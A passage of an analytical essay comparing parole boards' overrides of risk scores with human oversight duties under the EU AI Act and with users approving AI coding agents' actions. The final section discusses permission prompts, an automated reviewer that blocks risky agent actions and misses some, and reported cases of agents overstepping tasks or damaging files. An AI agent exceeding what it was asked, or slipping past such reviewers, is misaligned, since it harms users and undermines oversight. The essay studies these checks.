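The grant rate had recovered to about 72% by 2018, before the new act passed. The department credited its own policies and training for board members. Supporters of the bill wanted to put those practices into law so that a later board could not abandon them. Anyone who compared grant rates before and after the act, starting in 2000, would therefore credit the act with a rise that preceded it.

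The analysis also reported that 31% of people released in Michigan reoffended, compared with 68% nationally. That comparison is misleading because Michigan's figure counts returns to prison within three years, while the national figure counts arrests, and many people who are arrested don't go back to prison.

Little evidence suggests a jump in parole since the act. Metro Times, using the department's figures, reported that parole releases rose by 5.7% in 2024 while the grant rate fell slightly. But these totals include everyone eligible for parole. Even if the act had worked as its sponsors hoped, it could have affected only prisoners with high scores, recent crimes and fairly short minimum terms.

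New York's record is also hard to interpret. Its board became more lenient in 2017 and again in 2018, but the rule on COMPAS departures took effect with only about three months of 2017 left, too late to explain most of the first increase. The rule or the new members who had joined the board may have contributed to the second.

Grant rates for other states don't settle the matter either. The Prison Policy Initiative's table of hearings and grants runs from 2019 to 2024, so it doesn't cover the years before Hawaii's or Mississippi's law. It does cover the start of Vermont's, but the pandemic was disrupting prisons then. Some states also count people as paroled when they still have to finish a programme before they can leave, so grants could rise without anyone being released earlier.

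There is no good evidence here that requiring reasons reduces needless refusals. A legally enforceable presumption has a clearer effect in some individual cases, as Acoli's release shows, but it could have little effect on a board's total refusals if members who lose one ground for refusal switch to another. The yearly breakdown that Michigan requires could reveal such a shift.

### The case for leaving boards some room

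Nobody can list in advance every fact that might make a release unwise, such as the location of McBrayer's planned home. Justice Kyra Bolden agreed with restoring his parole but was troubled that the board had placed him so close to the victim when neither of them wanted it. The grant barred him from her county and required him to wear a GPS device. A board free to consider such a problem can look for another address, add a condition or wait. Under the 2018 list, the board could probably treat a bad location as a fault in the parole plan, but it would have to connect that fault to public safety.

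Wang reports that many boards are short of members while their caseloads grow, and she thinks rushed decisions are likely to be refusals. Demanding a detailed explanation for every override could leave members even less time to read files, and they might just write better boilerplate. Requiring a full explanation only when the board refuses a low-risk person would focus the work on the decisions where errors are most likely to go unnoticed. But it would also encourage tired members to grant parole to save time.

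Victims have a different complaint, that each new hearing makes them go through the crime again. Randy Gilbert, who survived an attack by a serial killer in 1979, described the difficulty in WCMU's *A pair of bills would give state parole board the ability to* (2022). Michigan had been reviewing prisoners denied parole every year if they had high or average scores, and every two years if they had low scores. In 2022, Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a law that lets the board wait up to five years. She said that survivors of horrific crimes should not have to relive their trauma every year, according to Michigan Public's *Parole opportunities diminish for some in prison* (2022).

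Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4562* (2022) requires a majority of the board to sign the waiver. The board must find that the usual reviews would cause further harm to a victim or a victim's surviving family, that only a delay can reduce the harm, and that the case has unique circumstances. It must also find that it had no interest in granting parole at the last review.

Those conditions address a real harm, but they do not require the board to find that the prisoner is dangerous. Even a prisoner with a high score could wait five years for another review if the board had a permitted reason to refuse him the first time. If the reason was an inadequate parole plan, he might fix it within months but have no hearing at which to show that he had. The board could protect victims while burdening prisoners less by reusing victims' earlier statements, or by holding a review on the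 file when only the release plan has changed.

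## Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI and designs that audit both kinds of error

Michigan's list of permitted reasons stops a parole board from rejecting some favourable scores. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, tries to ensure that people can reject an AI system's suggestions. Human oversight is one of the special duties the Act sets for "high-risk" systems, which are those whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

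### What Article 14 requires

The main duty falls on the provider, the company or agency that develops the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output (automation bias)
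- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

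Colorado's parole board members already have most of these powers. A provider could meet every item on the list even if the board using its system rejected nearly every recommendation to release.

### Which criminal justice tools count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 6(d) covers assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Examples on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page include tools used by probation officers to inform parole decisions, by prisons and criminal courts to predict reoffending, and by police to score young suspects in detention. The Act bans some predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality. The ban does not cover parole tools because a prisoner's conviction is a verifiable fact that links the prisoner to a crime.

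Software that only checks a probation officer's form for gaps or sorts records into a case file is exempt from the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, a separate category covers AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law, for example by drafting judgments.

An agency can't avoid the duties by leaving the final decision to a person. The Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out. But the duties might not apply to a very simple tool, because the Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think the credit score of the German company SCHUFA doesn't meet that definition. A points system that officials can calculate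 by hand, like Colorado's, might not either.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14.

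The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are marked as open to comment. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), they cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on how to comply is still to come. The final version is expected at the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

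### Overseers who override too much

Article 14 mentions the risk of relying too much on a system but not the risk of overriding it too often or mostly in one direction. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, and that there is little explanation for this in the legislative history. They warn that measures against this bias may cause people to overcorrect and discount correct output. A provider anxious to comply might, for example, have its system display warnings that it may be unreliable so that overseers reject more of its output. The deployer and the people whose cases were wrongly overridden would then bear the consequences.

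Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act could reflect a choice to accept some human error to keep decisions in human hands. The choice is defensible, but in parole the errors can keep people in prison needlessly, and liberty is one of the rights that oversight is supposed to protect. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 already covers such errors because it is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights when a system is in use, but it does not explicitly require anyone to look for them.

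A technical standard on human oversight could fill the gap. European standards bodies are drafting one, and the German standards institute DIN took public comments on it from August to 7 October 2026. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and the means to disregard, override and reverse output. No heading mentions excessive or one-sided overriding, although the clause on retrospective review could cover it. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

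European privacy law may favor frequent overrides. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on a score, even when a person could decide otherwise. Some regulators warn in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Under that test, the Colorado parole board's many cautious overrides would be good evidence that its members decide independently, whether or not they were right to refuse those people parole.

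### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggests people can't do so reliably. People often reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. Explaining the algorithm does not reliably help and can make them trust wrong advice more.

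He also cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. So a judge's power to override can add bias as well as remove it.

Green attributes part of the problem to the job agencies give their staff. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The agency also wants consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the people, without saying which should take priority. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them.

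Green's other main objection is that oversight rules make it easier for leaders to blame employees for an algorithm's failures, because they can always point to someone who could have overridden the output. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet police leaders had chosen the system, and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

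Similarly, a legislature can take credit for adopting an evidence-based parole instrument and leave the board to answer for any release that goes wrong, which gives board members another reason to refuse parole.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan before the algorithm was used. If the algorithm needed frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve or drop it.

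### Defences of human review

Defenders of oversight accept many of these failures but blame the conditions in which people work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collects examples. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others:

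1. The system gives the overseer a way to intervene.
2. She has the information she needs to judge its output.
3. She has real authority to override it.
4. Her intentions fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce risks and considers everyone affected.

Colorado's board largely meets the first three conditions, so better training and a clearer screen would probably do little to reduce its cautious overrides. The fourth is harder to meet. In 2025 the European Commission's research centre published experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A parole board member whose governor punishes failed releases is under similar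 pressure, although a decision about prison may weigh more on her conscience than one about a loan.

Another defence is that people sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites the Allegheny County study as an example. His advice to improve the algorithm is sound, but improvements can stall, as Colorado's have, and officials have to decide cases in the meantime.

There is also a moral argument, which Green acknowledges, that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of parole, but not to leave that person's decisions unchecked. The EDPS treats oversight as only one safeguard among several. Green's demand for evidence that overseers do their job well is therefore compatible with keeping them. Seven changes to how agencies supervise overseers could supply some of that evidence or make needless refusals less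 likely.

### Counting overrides in each direction

The easiest change is to report cautious and lenient override rates separately. Suppose an agency's tool recommends release for 600 of 1,000 prisoners each year and refusal for the other 400, and an auditor compares two years.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious overrides | 160 | 40 |
| Lenient overrides | 40 | 160 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% |
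| Cautious rate | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Lenient rate | 10% | 40% |
| People released | 480 | 720 |
| Predicted reoffending after lenient overrides | 55% | 55% |
| Actual reoffending after lenient overrides | 35% (14 people) | 53% (85 people) |

The officials had gone from mostly cautious to mostly lenient overrides, and releases had risen by half. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would report no change.

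The last two rows help explain the reversal. In year 1, people released against the tool's advice reoffended much less than it predicted, so the officials seem to have known something that was not reflected in the scores. In year 2, such people reoffended about as often as predicted. The officials had mainly become willing to release people at higher risk. If the agency's stated limit was 50%, they were now exceeding it on average.

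Colorado's eleven-year series shows that such a reversal can happen. If the two rates are published, officials may try to make them equal, for instance by releasing a few people unwisely to look balanced. Honest error correction can also lean one way, so equal rates should not be the goal. An auditor who finds a large gap should examine cases without presuming that the officials were wrong.

### Separating risk from the decision to release

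An agency could also have the official record her own estimate of the prisoner's risk before she sees the score. After seeing it, she could revise her estimate, and would then decide on release and record any other aims, such as punishment. If she put the risk at 20% and refused parole, the record would show that she either required a lower risk for release or refused for a reason other than risk.

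Green cites experiments in which people used algorithmic advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Those experiments did not test whether separating risk from values helps. It might, because other studies he cites found that seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight in simulated cases. People may not notice this shift.

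But an official who has already decided to refuse release can write down a high risk estimate, and nobody will find out if it was wrong because outcomes are seen only for people who are released. The agency could have someone with no say in the release decision make the estimate, though this would take more staff time.

The recorded estimates would be more useful if the agency had publicly set its release threshold in advance. A legislature or commission would state how much worse it considers a failed release than a needless refusal. If it chose a ratio of two to one, the threshold would be a 33% risk, and an official who refused to release someone with a 20% risk would have to give a reason other than risk. Article 14 does not require anyone to set this ratio.

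Publishing a threshold would probably influence officials without binding them, as the legislature's cut-off did with Kentucky's judges. Politics is the larger obstacle, because a state that publishes a threshold of 33% openly accepts that up to a third of the riskiest people it releases will reoffend. After a notorious crime, opponents would quote that number, and legislators might lower it. Voters could at least see that change, as they could when Alabama's board tightened its guidelines, whereas a board member can lower her private threshold without telling anyone.

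### Reviewing refusals as well as releases

The police and the press look into failed releases. An agency could have refusals examined too, by sending a random sample to a second reviewer. In year 1 of the audit, officials refused 160 people whom the tool would have released. Suppose reviewers read 50 of those files, mixed with files of people who were released, without knowing what the first official decided. If they would have released 20 of the 50, the best estimate is that they would have released 64 of the 160, with a margin of error from about 46 to 82. The sample should also include refusals that the tool recommended, since the tool and the official can make the same mistake.

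Random selection matters because officials would not know which refusals someone would check. A needless refusal would then carry some cost for them.

Colorado's experience is discouraging, because a second member already reviews each decision at a regular hearing and the cautious overrides remain. However, those reviewers are colleagues who can face the same blame, and they don't decide independently. Reviewers from outside the board might be less cautious, but nobody seems to have tested this. Their reviews could measure disagreement but couldn't show who was right, because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

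Article 14 requires two competent people to each confirm an identification from a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in public places, before a deployer acts on it. The rule covers only positive matches, which makes sense when a false match could lead to an arrest. National or EU law may exempt police and border authorities from the rule as disproportionate. In parole, a similar check would have to cover refusals, because those are the decisions that take away someone's liberty.

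Appeals let the people affected choose which decisions get reviewed. Giving prisoners the same right to appeal as prosecutors and victims would remove the imbalance in Michigan's rules. England and Wales already allow challenges from both sides.

Prosecutors and prisoners may have equal rights to appeal but use them unequally, because prosecutors have lawyers and prisoners often don't. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey let people ask for human review after an automated decision, and Green objects that many will lack the knowledge or means to ask. A prisoner who appeals also stays in prison while he waits, so the harm has already begun. An agency could review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appeals, since random review doesn't depend on anyone's resources.

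### Results for each official

Angelova and colleagues suggested giving bail judges general feedback. An agency could go further and send each official a regular report on her own decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier mention a related proposal, from efforts to reduce bias in American courts, to record decisions until they form a track record, since a single decision rarely proves bias. They also suggest that experts check how long overseers took over each decision. This might reveal overseers who rubber-stamp decisions, but not those who read every file carefully and still refuse too many people.

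A report that covered only releases would add to the one-sided feedback and might make her more cautious. The report should therefore also include how often second reviewers disagreed with her refusals and how the people she refused behaved after leaving prison at the end of their sentences, though those later outcomes are an imperfect guide.

The main difficulty is the small number of cases per official. If an official made 20 lenient overrides and seven of those people reoffended, her observed failure rate would be 35%, but the true rate could be below 20% or above 50%. A governor or newspaper that ranked officials on such figures would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would add to the fear of blame that the report was meant to offset. The agency could instead give each official her results privately and publish only the totals.

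### Limiting the permitted reasons

Another design allows officials to override a recommendation only for listed reasons, as Michigan does for some refusals. Officials must then identify relevant information that the score leaves out, and they cannot rely on reasons that the legislature rejects. Agencies can also require a written justification and a supervisor's approval, two safeguards that Green says need more research. The Allegheny County study suggests that officials can still make useful overrides when they need a supervisor's approval.

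A closed list can't include every broken-leg case, though. It might also conflict with Article 14, under which an overseer must be able to override a high-risk system "in any particular situation". Adding an "other" category would avoid both problems if a second reviewer checked every use of it. The same rule would have to apply to lenient overrides, because otherwise officials would find it easier to depart from the tool in one direction than the other.

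The reasons on the list also have to be good ones. The US federal probation policy on sex offences was also a permitted reason for an override, and it made the risk categories nearly useless for the people it covered. An agency that adopts a list should therefore test each reason against later outcomes and remove any that don't predict them, unless it openly keeps them for another purpose.

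## Human approval of AI agents' actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. A coding agent, for example, can read and edit a program's files, run tests and install packages. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of these steps. Like a parole board member who receives a recommendation to release, the user can refuse what a machine has proposed. But Colorado's board refuses nearly half of the people its instrument recommends for release, while users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, refuse about 3% of its requests.

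### How permission prompts work

A permission prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do, such as run a command or change a file. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. If she refuses, the agent can look for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction that can control almost anything on a computer.

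A company can reduce the number of prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and websites it can reach. The company can also have another AI model approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read files and edit the current project freely, while a second model checks riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Users can also turn off the prompts without replacing them with another check.

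### How often users approve, interrupt and switch off prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither article gives a sample size, so the rise may reflect different users rather than changing habits. The August article reports that 62% of users had at some point skipped all prompts or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

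Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how often people who signed up after 19 September 2025 let the agent run without manual approval. According to Blockchain News, they did so in about 20% of sessions when they were new and over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic acknowledges, in text reprinted by The Greek Courier, that some of them may simply have been changing a default they had never liked. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

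*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code approved actions without close review about as often as the rest, so checking the code and checking the actions seem to be separate habits.

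*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handled approval prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may have overstated how careful they are.

### Were the approvals mistakes?

A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If 1% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. As with parole, researchers need to measure two error rates, the share of harmful commands that reviewers approve and the share of harmless commands that they reject.

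Anthropic tested human approval of an AI agent's actions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Once in each coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers worked in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the agent and has an interest in letting it run for longer. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

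*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people wrongly approve or wrongly refuse an AI agent's actions. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the tasks and refused 6% of those the tasks required.

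One of the unrequested actions was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. The approval rate for the others was 32%, still far above the 6%. But some participants may have wanted things they hadn't requested, such as the $12 travel insurance.

### Who pays for a refusal

When a parole board refuses release, the harm falls on the prisoner, who has little power over the board. A user who refuses an agent's action holds up a task they want done. In the earlier threshold formula, *d* is therefore small for the board member and large for the user, so the same account predicts many refusals by the board and many approvals by the user.

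Those approvals are excessive, though, only if someone else bears part of the harm when an action goes wrong. A user whose agent can damage only her own files bears the consequences of both kinds of mistake, so she has no selfish reason to approve more than she should.

| Overseer | Who pays for a needless refusal | Who pays for a harmful approval | Predicted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole board member | The prisoner | New victims, and the member if there is a scandal | Too many refusals |
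| User whose agent can affect only her own files | The user | The user | No lean either way |
| User whose agent can affect other people | The user | Partly colleagues, customers or strangers | Too many approvals |
| Company security reviewer | Developers who have to wait | The company, and the reviewer if it blames her | Too many refusals |

As predicted, people in both experiments approved actions too often. Incentives alone do not explain this well, because the participants had no real task to finish and could not harm anyone.

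### Fatigue, unclear prompts and agents that are usually right

Prompt fatigue explains some of this. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, they missed more than four-fifths of these commands.

Seeing fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful either. One group set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always take them, could never take them or had to ask first. This group saw an average of 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that decided on every action, but it stopped 40% of the unrequested actions while the other group stopped 60%. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment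 had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Better information may help, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without checking, including destructive commands.

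Users also have a reason to skip reading approval prompts when the agent is usually reliable. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly, and one command in 1,000 would do damage that takes the user five hours to repair. If she approves without reading, she loses an expected 18 seconds per prompt, slightly less than reading would take, so she is right not to read even though she bears all the damage. If the same command would also take up five hours of her colleagues' time, the expected loss doubles to 36 seconds. Reading would then save the group time on average, but she would still lose time by doing it.

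Users do push back when they have more reason to. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. This fits the incentive account, because a bad plan can waste the user's own time, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands and easier to understand.

Evidence from real work is mixed. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervened mainly to keep their own tasks from failing. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command, though risky commands may just be rarer than misunderstandings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, as one would expect if they feared their employer would blame them.

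Other explanations fit less well. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt essential operations, approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Their employers would presumably hold them responsible for any harm, which counts against the explanation that they were careless because strangers would bear it.

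Developers who had heard about other people's accidents were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Alabama's parole board became stricter after the Guntersville killings, but its members had reason to fear for their jobs, whereas a developer who reads about someone else's deleted database faces no new penalty.

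Inattention therefore seems to explain the mistakes in the experiments better than incentives do, although incentives may add to mistakes in real work. None of these studies changed who bore the consequences of a refusal while keeping the prompts the same. A researcher could do that by paying one group for finished tasks and another for avoiding damage.

### Security reviewers and automated reviewers

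A company's security reviewer who approves AI agents' actions is in a similar position to a parole board member. If she approves an action that leaks customer data, the company may blame her, but if she blocks a harmless one, a developer in another department has to wait. She will therefore probably block too many actions.

The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated approving prompts, but the security and legal side thought skipping them was too dangerous to allow. One engineer, Kai, now uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks every code review the agent does for other teams on his behalf. This is a vendor's story about a customer, and it doesn't show how often security staff block harmless actions.

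Developers also have more power than prisoners, because they can complain to a manager or work around a rule they find too slow. Engineers at Gusto, another of Anthropic's customers, were leaning towards turning the checks off because they were tired of the prompts. A strict reviewer could therefore end up with less oversight than a moderate one, which can't happen to a parole board.

The designers of an automated reviewer have to decide how cautious it should be, even though it has no deadline or job to protect. Anthropic tested auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A quick first check, with instructions to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of flagged actions cut needless blocks to 0.4% but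 raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose to use both checks, accepting more misses for fewer interruptions. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Where the comparison with parole fails

People who approve AI agents' actions can face far more decisions than parole board members do. In fiscal 2023, Colorado held about 395 regular hearings with a recommendation per board member. According to Anthropic, a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and at 100 a day she would pass 395 within a week. Yan's participants took less than eight seconds per decision when every action needed their approval. Requiring a written reason or a second reviewer, as some parole systems do, would be practical only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

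Companies can also limit the damage from a wrong approval in advance by running the agent in a sandbox, which works whatever the user clicks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Parole conditions such as a GPS device, by contrast, discourage crime but don't make it impossible.

Needlessly blocking an agent's action also does far less harm than needlessly denying parole. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, it wastes people's time, but the agent usually finds another way with one more attempt. A prisoner wrongly denied parole stays in prison and may wait a year or more for another hearing.

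Many wrong approvals are also reversible. Developers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo most edits to a project, but they can't take back a leaked password or a sent email. Users seem to know the difference. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

When a parolee kills someone, the public hears about it, but an agent's harmful action may go unnoticed. A command can expose a password, for example, without leaving a trace in the finished code. A user who approves thousands of prompts and sees nothing go wrong may conclude that the prompts don't matter. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time.

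The biggest difference is that a company can find out what a blocked action would have done, while a parole board can't find out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended. The company can run the action in an isolated copy of the system and record the result, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. It can also plant a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did, and know the right answer beforehand. But an isolated copy can't show some effects, such as how a customer would have reacted to an email or what a stranger would have done with leaked data.
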